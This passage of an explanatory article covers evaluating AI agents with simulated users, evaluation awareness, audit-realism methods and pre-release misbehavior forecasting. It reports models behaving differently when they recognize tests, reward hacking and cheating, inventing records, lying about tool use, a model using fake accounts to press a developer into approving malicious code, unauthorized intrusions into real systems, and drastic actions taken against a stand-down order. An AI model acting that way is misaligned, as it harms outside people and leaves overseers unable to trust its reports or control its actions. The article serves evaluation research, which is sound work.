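Results for real systems are less clear-cut. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked twelve search systems and agreed with the official ranking on about 83% of pairs, but the uncertainty was large. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users with detailed profiles rated tutoring and writing assistants much as people did. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle other people's emotions, compared two simulators' rankings with a human one and found correlations of 0.82 and 0.70. But each simulator gave a higher score to its own underlying model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 were several places lower in the human ranking. An airline choosing between two models therefore shouldn't use either of them to simulate customers.

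This kind of favoritism is hard to detect with existing checks on simulators. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten deliberate faults, such as approving broken work or favoring one agent, and then applied four published sets of checks. Three sets each detected five or six faults, and the one adapted from the Sim2Real study detected none. All four missed the favoritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own checks caught all ten faults, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

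The strongest evidence against relying on an unrealistic simulator comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which trained copies of one small model as assistants, each in conversation with a different simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on what real people had written to chatbots. In a study with 283 people doing writing tasks, the assistant trained with the first simulator did no better than the original model, winning 51% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the second simulator won 58% of comparisons against the original and 57% against the assistant trained with the first.

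Tests with the role-playing simulator did not reveal this difference. Language-model judges gave the two trained assistants 88.5 and 88.7 points out of 100 for their conversations with it. Both assistants were then tested with a simulator they had not encountered, which was trained on a later set of human messages. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 73.0, and the other scored 82.8. The first assistant had learned to do well with an easy simulated user, so testing it with that same simulated user hid its weakness.

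More realistic role-playing improved the trained assistant, but less than the human-data simulator did. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant trained with plain role-play beat the original assistant in 55% of comparisons. Starting the simulated conversations with real first messages raised this to 60%, and adding personas raised it to 61%. The assistant trained with the human-data simulator won 68%. Using a larger model as the simulator raised that figure to 75% but did not improve the role-play results.

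These results come from small models in ordinary chat, without tools, and the simulators made no clear difference on math and coding tasks. A simulator trained on human messages also isn't always better. UserLM-8B, a small model with similar training, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index and sometimes wrote as the customer-service agent instead of the customer. The most useful training data for the airline would be transcripts of its own refund conversations.

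As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing every version of an agent with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with the leading versions. If the ranking changes, the team should trust the one from real people, provided that the difference is too large to be due to chance.

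## When the agent recognizes the test

An agent can sometimes tell that it is being tested, even when people play the customers. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. For example, the airline's simulated database might hold only 40 passengers with one booking each, and the callers might all have unusually dramatic problems. If the agent acts differently because it recognizes the test, the sweep measures its behavior under test, which may differ from how it treats real customers.

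Adding configurations doesn't help if all 400 contain the same signs of a test. Results would agree across the five wordings and two simulated users because the agent suspects a test in every case. Repeated runs have the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, describes a method for estimating how likely a model is to write that it is in a test. The signal was present before the model had produced any reasoning, which implies that the likelihood depends mainly on the prompt. Ten runs from one prompt therefore start with much the same level of suspicion.

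### A bias with two factors

Let a be the share of runs in which the agent believes it is in a test, and let d be the difference this belief makes to the rate of some behavior (the rate when aware minus the rate when unaware). The overall rate is then the unaware rate plus a × d. If the agent reacts to the belief in the same way in simulation and in real use, subtracting one overall rate from the other gives

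simulated rate − real rate = (a in simulation − a in real use) × d.

Suppose the refund agent pays 5% of callers who fail the identity check when it thinks they are real, but 1% when it thinks it is in a test. It recognizes 95% of simulated runs as tests and mistakes 5% of real calls for tests. Among callers who fail the check, the sweep will show a wrongful payment rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%, while the real rate is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%. The bias is (0.95 − 0.05) × (1% − 5%) = −3.6 points.

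The bias disappears if either factor is zero. Simulated runs give the right rate for an agent that recognizes every test but behaves the same anyway, and for one that suspects a test as often in real calls as in simulated ones.

### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so in the reasoning, and acting on that recognition, none of which guarantees another. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers have found that the abilities to recognize a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently.

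*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether a conversation is a test shows that it can tell, but not that it had noticed while it was working. Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. To study this silent recognition, researchers have used a model trained to add type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code in tests but not in deployment. When that model adds type hints without mentioning a test, they know it recognized one silently, but ordinary models have no such marker.

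In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took three measurements on GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each finished trajectory and classified it as real use or a test. A monitor looked for reasoning in which GPT-5.2 stated that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming," or reasoning about how the work would be overseen. The researchers applied all three to real ChatGPT conversations, to replays in which GPT-5.2 rewrote the last reply of a real conversation, and to six groups of traditional tests.

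| Source of the trajectories | Detector classed as a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
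| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The zeros for the last four groups are expected, because those tests measure ability rather than alignment. The reward-hacking row is more worrying. The detector recognized every trajectory, and GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in three quarters of them, but it said it was in an alignment test in only about one in 80. A team that searched only for such statements would think awareness was rare.

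Detection often relied on simple clues. The detector's reasoning mentioned exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests tended to come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The review also cites a study of 37 open-weight models in which detection mostly tracked the format of the benchmark. An airline's simulated customer conversations don't look like exams, so the refund agent might recognize fewer than 99% of them as tests.

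Replayed traffic scored like real traffic partly because it differs only in the last reply. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. Normally, a new model would continue an older model's conversations, and the older model's style might look unfamiliar.

The detector had an advantage over an agent at work because it saw the whole trajectory and the researchers had told it to look for tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats unprompted statements as a lower bound on awareness and prompted detection as closer to an upper bound. For GPT-5.2 in the reward-hacking tests, the two measures give a range of 1.2% to 100%.

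### Comparing test and real transcripts in pairs

A judge can also rate how realistic a single transcript looks, but such ratings are unreliable. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. They preferred the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which a judge mistakes the test transcript for the real one. The judge receives one transcript of each kind, without labels, and picks the one more likely to come from a real user. A judge that can't tell them apart would produce a win rate of 50%.

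In a study published in March 2026, Petri's auditor gave Sonnet 4.5 coding tasks that included a test no correct code could pass, and told the model not to change the tests. The researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tools and code to copy or adapt. Across 50 audits, each compared with 25 of the first author's own coding sessions, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for an auditor to keep track of.

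Reward hacking did not change significantly, which could mean that awareness has little effect on it. But the judge still spotted the improved audit about two times in three, so the target may have recognized it too. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behavior only when they are more than 99% sure which setting they are in. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, reward hacking rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

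In one scenario, the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Adding real materials left the win rate near 0%, because the topic of shutdown itself revealed the test. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

A dramatic subject can make real conversations look like tests. When the researchers paired real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. A simulated harmful scenario therefore shouldn't be expected to reach a 50% win rate against everyday conversations, since a real harmful one wouldn't either. The airline should compare its simulated bereavement calls with real bereavement calls. If the agent also suspects the real ones, the difference in awareness is small, and so is the bias, even though the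 simulation looks contrived. But suspicion of a finished transcript may not carry over to live behavior. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 mentioned a test in only about 1% of their replies to real harmful requests.

Making each message sound human isn't enough either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an auditor that could request user messages from a model imitating real chatbot users. In tests of flattery, this raised the win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47% but didn't improve the win rate of the whole conversation. The judge cited unrealistic user behavior 7% of the time instead of 21%, but it still cited the harmful subject and the neat way the story unfolded. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often mentioned a harmful subject but rarely a neat story, so the story is the more promising thing to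 fix. For the airline, that might mean letting callers wander off topic or hang up halfway through a claim.

A win rate close to 50% is possible when almost everything in the transcript is real. Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model supply the tool results in the final turn. The judge saw the shared beginning and two endings, one real and one simulated. The simulator's win rate was 11.6% at first and rose to 49.5% when it had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. Simulating one turn is easier than inventing a whole session, and the researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against the same kind of judge.

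### Critique refinement and a real scaffold

If no real session fits the behavior under study, the auditor has to invent one. In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues introduced critique refinement, which improves each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it:

1. The auditor drafts a message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation with the draft and criticizes anything that looks unlike real use.
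3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

In the main version, the auditor starts with four drafts and puts each through two rounds of criticism. The four survivors then meet in a knockout tournament, and the winner goes to the target. The researchers tried this on 149 of Petri's seeds:

| Target | Win rate in standard audits | Win rate with critique refinement |
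|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The win rate roughly tripled for the two Claude models and rose even more for GPT-5.5, but it stayed well below 50% for all four target models. Opus 4.8 could still pick out the audit in 93 of 100 pairs. These gains may overstate how well the method works, because the target model chose the winning drafts and was also the final judge. Stated awareness is a separate check, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored it. It fell clearly for three of the targets, while GPT-5.5 showed very little to begin with.

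The extra computing could instead be used for longer audits with several branches. On a subset of 50 seeds, with Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement. But the worst branch showed more concerning behavior than the refined audits. A team searching for failures might therefore prefer the branched audits, while a team worried that the agent is behaving well only because it recognizes the test might prefer the refined ones.

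The same study tested Dish (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), the Petri add-on that runs the target inside a real coding scaffold. Dish intercepts the traffic between the scaffold and the model so the auditor can supply the user's messages and the tool results. On 24 coding seeds, the win rate with Dish rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were small enough to be due to chance.

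Dish alone didn't make the models mention tests less often. Combining it with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model and cut Claude Opus 4.7's score for stated awareness from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a model that stops mentioning tests can still be able to spot them. With both methods, GPT-5.5's win rate was only 9%.

Dramatic subjects don't explain all of the remaining gap. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, then compared each audit with the session it came from. Even with the same task, neither method alone brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

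Critique refinement also changed how the targets behaved. Scores for concerning behavior rose for Gemini 3.5 Flash, rose slightly for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. But the refined audits were also longer, built up more gradually and contained less blatant requests, so the score changes alone don't show that the Claude models had been hiding bad behavior or that GPT-5.5 had been misbehaving because it was being tested.

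In the standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The realistic audits never combined these conditions. Sonnet 4.6 refused obviously harmful requests but went along with some that arrived as part of routine work. These differences in behavior could have occurred without any change in the models' awareness of being tested.

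The refined audits also drifted from their instructions. For GPT-5.5, the score for how closely the audits followed the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73, mainly because its criticisms often strayed from the audit's purpose. Its concerning behavior also fell on the seeds where the auditor stayed on the subject, so drift doesn't fully explain the decrease.

### Which way awareness pushes behavior

To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers need to change whether the model believes it is being tested without changing the situation. One method is steering, which strengthens or suppresses a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites steering experiments in which the effect on safety-related behavior differed between models in both size and direction.

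Most of the evidence on Claude suggests that awareness of being tested improves its behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stating this awareness sometimes made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed as traps. Suppressing awareness in Claude Mythos Preview also increased misbehavior, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse it, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. The effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that awareness has had only modest effects on its behavior.

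*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and admittedly tentative experiment in which a plain hint affected a newer model much more than its predecessor. The task tempted agents to cheat. Adding one line at the top, which described the environment as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour," cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also cheated about 0% of the time in almost every environment of a benchmark made of such traps, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. One task is weak evidence, but if an agent has learned to recognize traps, dozens of trap environments could easily produce consistent results that make it look honest.

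Google DeepMind collected several hundred Gemini trajectories from three test environments and had a judge read the model's reasoning. In one environment, for example, the agent must complete a clinic's patient records before an audit and can do so only by inventing data. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly reasoned that the situation was artificial as it did overall.

This average combined two opposite patterns. Gemini behaved better than usual when it took the situation for a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took it for a puzzle or fiction. It sometimes compared the task to a "capture the flag" contest, a hacking game in which breaking in is the goal. The researchers don't claim that these beliefs caused the difference, since they only sorted existing runs and didn't change what Gemini believed.

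The refund agent could show the same pattern. Suppose it pays 5% of callers who fail the identity check when it suspects nothing, 1% when it suspects a safety test and 9% when it suspects a game. If it suspects each equally often, it will pay 5% on average when it suspects either, and awareness will appear to have no effect. But the rate will rise if the scenario looks more like a game and fall if it looks more like a safety test.

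According to the review, a third group (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) found little effect in either direction. They inserted remarks about being in a test into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or removed such remarks, and let the models continue. The answers barely changed across four benchmarks. Runs in which the remarks occurred naturally also differed from runs without them by less than four percentage points overall. The models may have settled on an answer before they mentioned the test, or they may have remained aware of it after the remark was removed. The benchmarks also produced little unsafe behavior to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

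Aranguri and Bloom (2026), also cited in the review, did find that stating awareness of the test caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. The other study also included Kimi K2.5 among its eight models, so the results probably differ because of the benchmark or the method rather than the choice of model.

These findings can all be right, because they concern different models, tests and interventions. Steering changes the model's internal activity and may have side effects that cause misbehavior, while editing a sentence changes only what the model has written. Neither method provides a value of d that would apply to another agent.

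The uncertainty also affects claims of progress. Suppose an old version of the refund agent recognizes 50% of simulated runs and a new one recognizes 95%, but both pay 1% of unverified callers when they recognize the test and 5% when they don't. The measured payment rate will fall from 3% to 1.2% with no improvement for real customers.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's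 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

An agent can also mistake the real world for a test, which is more dangerous than the reverse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. An agent's behavior in an obvious simulation therefore matters even if it differs from its ordinary behavior, because the agent may act the same way when it wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

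### What an evaluator can correct

No standard correction exists for agents that recognize a test. Raising every measured rate of misbehavior would reduce the error for an agent that behaves better under test, but increase it for one that misbehaves more because it treats tests as games. For the same reason, Google DeepMind warns that a test may not provide even a one-sided bound, so the measured rate can't be assumed to be either a minimum or a maximum for the real rate.

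The airline could try to measure d for its own agent by announcing the test in half of the runs. Suppose the agent then pays 1% of unverified callers when it has been told and 1.2% when it hasn't. Those figures seem to show that awareness hardly matters. But the result depends on how often the agent had already recognized the test without the announcement:

| Already recognized the test | Wrongful payments when unaware | Wrongful payments in real calls |
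|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 21% | 20% |

The last column again assumes that the agent mistakes 5% of real calls for tests. The same experiment is compatible with a real rate of 1.2% or 20%, and the team can't tell which is right without measuring silent awareness, which Ahlqvist and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Fable 5.1's small response is similarly ambiguous, because being in a test may not have affected its behavior, or it may have already recognized the test. Even distinguishing 1.2% from 1% would take about 43,000 independent runs of each kind.

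Published measures of evaluation awareness don't establish how much it changes test results. Anthropic's reviewers examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits and judged that awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

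An evaluator can still use an experiment that changes an agent's awareness that it is being tested, but the two possible outcomes aren't equally informative. If a well-behaved agent starts paying the wrong callers once the team suppresses that awareness, Google DeepMind's researchers would consider the result worth reporting, even though the steering itself might have caused it. If a badly behaved agent improves, that is only weak evidence that it would behave well with real customers.

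Otherwise the evaluator should report the measured rate as a rate under test, along with the realism win rate against real calls of the same kind and how often the agent said it was being tested. Sometimes the evidence may not support even that limited claim. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of a model that appeared to recognize the test.

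A numerical correction requires real outcomes. The paired sample of real and simulated runs described earlier captures the effect of awareness, whatever its direction, as long as the agent can't tell that the real calls are part of a study. The sample would have to be large to measure wrongful payments, because at a true rate of 4.8%, 100 real calls from people who fail the identity check would produce only about five.

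## Checking simulated results against deployment

Even a simulation whose transcripts pass for real ones can give the wrong rate. To validate it, a team writes down its prediction before releasing the agent, then compares it with what happens with real users. Once the airline's team knew that the real success rate was 70%, it could tune its simulator to produce 70%, but the match wouldn't show whether the simulator could predict the success rate of the agent's next version. A team can't fit its forecast to the result if it has already recorded the forecast and fixed how, and over which weeks, it will measure the outcome.

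OpenAI has published a detailed attempt of this kind, including the forecasts that failed.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. Instead of inventing users, it takes the opening part of a real conversation, called a prefix, and has the new model continue it:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
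2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze a grading prompt for each kind. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

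For the refund agent, a prefix might end where a customer asks the old version, "So do I get my money back?" The new version writes the answer, and a judge decides whether it is right.

The researchers tested the method on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of those came from a two-week window that began a week after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers left out conversations with attached files and all traffic from business customers, software developers and users who don't share their data, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining chats.

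The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation.

### How good the forecasts were

These are some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies:

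| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast was far below the old rate, but the real rate more than tripled.

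A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts," real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

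That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe replies, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Some of the real changes also depend on very few conversations. GPT-5.1's rate for extremist content, 2.0 per 100,000, is based on roughly four conversations in a sample of about 200,000. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

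The direction of a change in rate is easier to forecast than its size because the researchers compare two simulated rates, and a bias common to both largely cancels. For hateful content, the simulated rates were too low for both models but correctly showed an increase, from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. The real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

OpenAI reports that its forecast rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The correlation between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, which makes these figures less impressive than they sound. For GPT-5.4, assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue would have worked about as well as the simulation. Across the 20 categories, the old rates have a correlation of 0.87 with the new ones, compared with 0.88 for the simulation, and both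 have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

The researchers had registered a formal test of this comparison in advance. If a forecast gives probability p to a behavior and the graders then flag K of N real replies, its penalty is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

A forecast gets a lower penalty when it gave the outcome a higher probability. For each of the 20 categories, the researchers subtracted the old rate's penalty from the simulation's. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of them. If the two methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The researchers therefore went through every combination of signs, about a million in total, and counted how many favored the simulation at least as much as the real result did. About two thirds did (p = 0.66), so the test gave no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

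Three common or badly forecast behaviors largely decided that result. In units of 0.0001, fabricated facts added 10.0 to the simulation's disadvantage and calculator hacking added 5.7, while lying about tools subtracted 9.7. The other 17 categories together added 0.5. Without fabricated facts, the total would have favored the simulation. A test that depends so much on a few categories could easily miss a real but modest advantage.

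Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the nine categories that changed less, it was closer in only three. Nobody knows before release which categories will change by that much, and choosing them afterward biases the comparison against the old rate, which is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each.

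The history of the forecasts shows why the filing date matters. The team registered its first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Comparing the second set with the old rates gave p = 0.20. The team then discovered that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rate look like a much worse predictor than it was. Correcting that number raised p to 0.66, close to the 0.64 for the March forecasts.

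A second correction, to the challenging-prompts estimates, also weakened the case for the simulation. The simulation still beat those estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat the result as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

The search for unlisted misbehavior had an explicit detection limit. In 700,000 conversations, a behavior with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, which rules out any with a rate above 0.003% if the audit detects every behavior that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is thin, since it consists of one success with a fairly common behavior. The team went back to GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared,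 and found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release.

### Finding out what went wrong

To separate the error caused by changes in what users ask from the error caused by an imperfect replay, Williams and colleagues took a third measurement. After GPT-5.4's release, they replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. Let F be the original forecast, made with GPT-5.2's prefixes, S the rate in this second replay, and R the real rate. Then

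R / F = (R / S) × (S / F).

R and S involve the same model and mix of conversations, so R / S measures the error from the replay environment. S and F involve the same model and environment, so S / F measures the error from using old prefixes. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel, and the forecast can look accurate even when both errors are large.

Old prefixes caused surprisingly little error. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Since the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was that replays ran the model on different software from that used to serve real users, a mismatch it has since fixed. A replay can also return different tool results, which would matter for a behavior such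 as browser misuse.

The airline can apply the same idea to differences in percentage points. Suppose replays of old calls predict that a new agent will make the right decision 80% of the time, but the real rate is 70%. When the team replays the new agent on its own first month of calls, the agent gets 78%. Of the 10-point error, 2 points come from the change in the calls and 8 from the replay environment, perhaps because the replayed payment tool never times out.

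The team can't do the full decomposition until after release, but it can check the environment earlier by replaying the current agent on its own past calls and comparing the result with that agent's known rate. If the two don't match, a forecast for the new agent made with the same replay will probably be wrong too.

The choice of weeks also matters. Misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users may not have caused all the variation. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have worked better. Similarly, an airline's calls from last August may be a poor guide to the calls it will get in January.

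### Replaying agents that use tools

The hardest conversations to replay are those in which the agent acts. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would give realistic results, but it could also cause the damage that the team is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore used a language model to supply the tool results, as other simulators do, and gave it four aids:

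- The original session. If the new model repeats a call, the simulator can return the recorded result, including any failure. Such failures matter because they often set off misbehavior.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run a command there and return the actual output, as long as the command doesn't need the network.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions, which shows what a given tool normally returns.
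- Read-only access to network services, so the simulator can look up what a request would have returned without changing anything.

The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which its employees used GPT-5.4, replaying the last turn with GPT-5.5. Together, the four aids raised the realism win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, as described earlier, and each appeared to help on its own.

That is almost as high as a perfect simulator would score, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge. If GPT-5.4 hasn't learned that a certain command prints a warning, it will omit the warning from the simulated result and then fail to detect the omission when judging. The team strengthened the judge's instructions as it improved the simulator's, which made the test harder to pass but didn't supply any knowledge the model lacked. Engineers who use these tools every day, or a model from another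 developer, would be a more independent check.

Comparing a model's behavior in simulated and real sessions is a more direct test than checking whether the simulation looks real. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misaligned actions were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones, according to OpenAI. This is encouraging, but a model's own sessions are the easiest case to replay, because the simulator can return the recorded results when the model repeats its earlier actions. If a new model acts differently, the simulator has to generate more of the results. Replays may therefore be least accurate for the models that differ most from their predecessors, where the developer most needs a forecast. In the replays, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's real sessions.

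### Forecasts from public conversations

Because outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations, the team repeated the ChatGPT test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing them. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50%.

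In a related study of five OpenAI models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore correspond to a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110. Forecasts with this much error are useful for roughly screening a chatbot, but less so for estimating a particular rate.

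The forecasts were much worse for agentic behaviors, such as lying about tools or misreporting what the agent had finished. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in the six agentic categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The agentic forecasts also did worse on a separate statistical score. The likely reason is that WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

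Another obstacle for outsiders is that developers rarely publish a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was concentrated in concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because the grader could no longer see what the model had been unsure about.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Petri uses invented, dramatic situations, while WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats, so their agreement looks like the evidence that using different tests should provide.

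Sheahan and Carroll note that both scores may mostly reflect ordinary failings, such as following instructions badly or making things up, which could explain why they agree. If newer models are better at nearly everything, almost any two tests will rank them in the same order. The agreement would then be weak evidence of how a model behaves in the rare, serious situations that Petri is meant to explore. GPT-5.4 may also have favored models from its own developer. Replacing it with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also from OpenAI, so this doesn't rule out favoritism.

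### What an accurate forecast can hide

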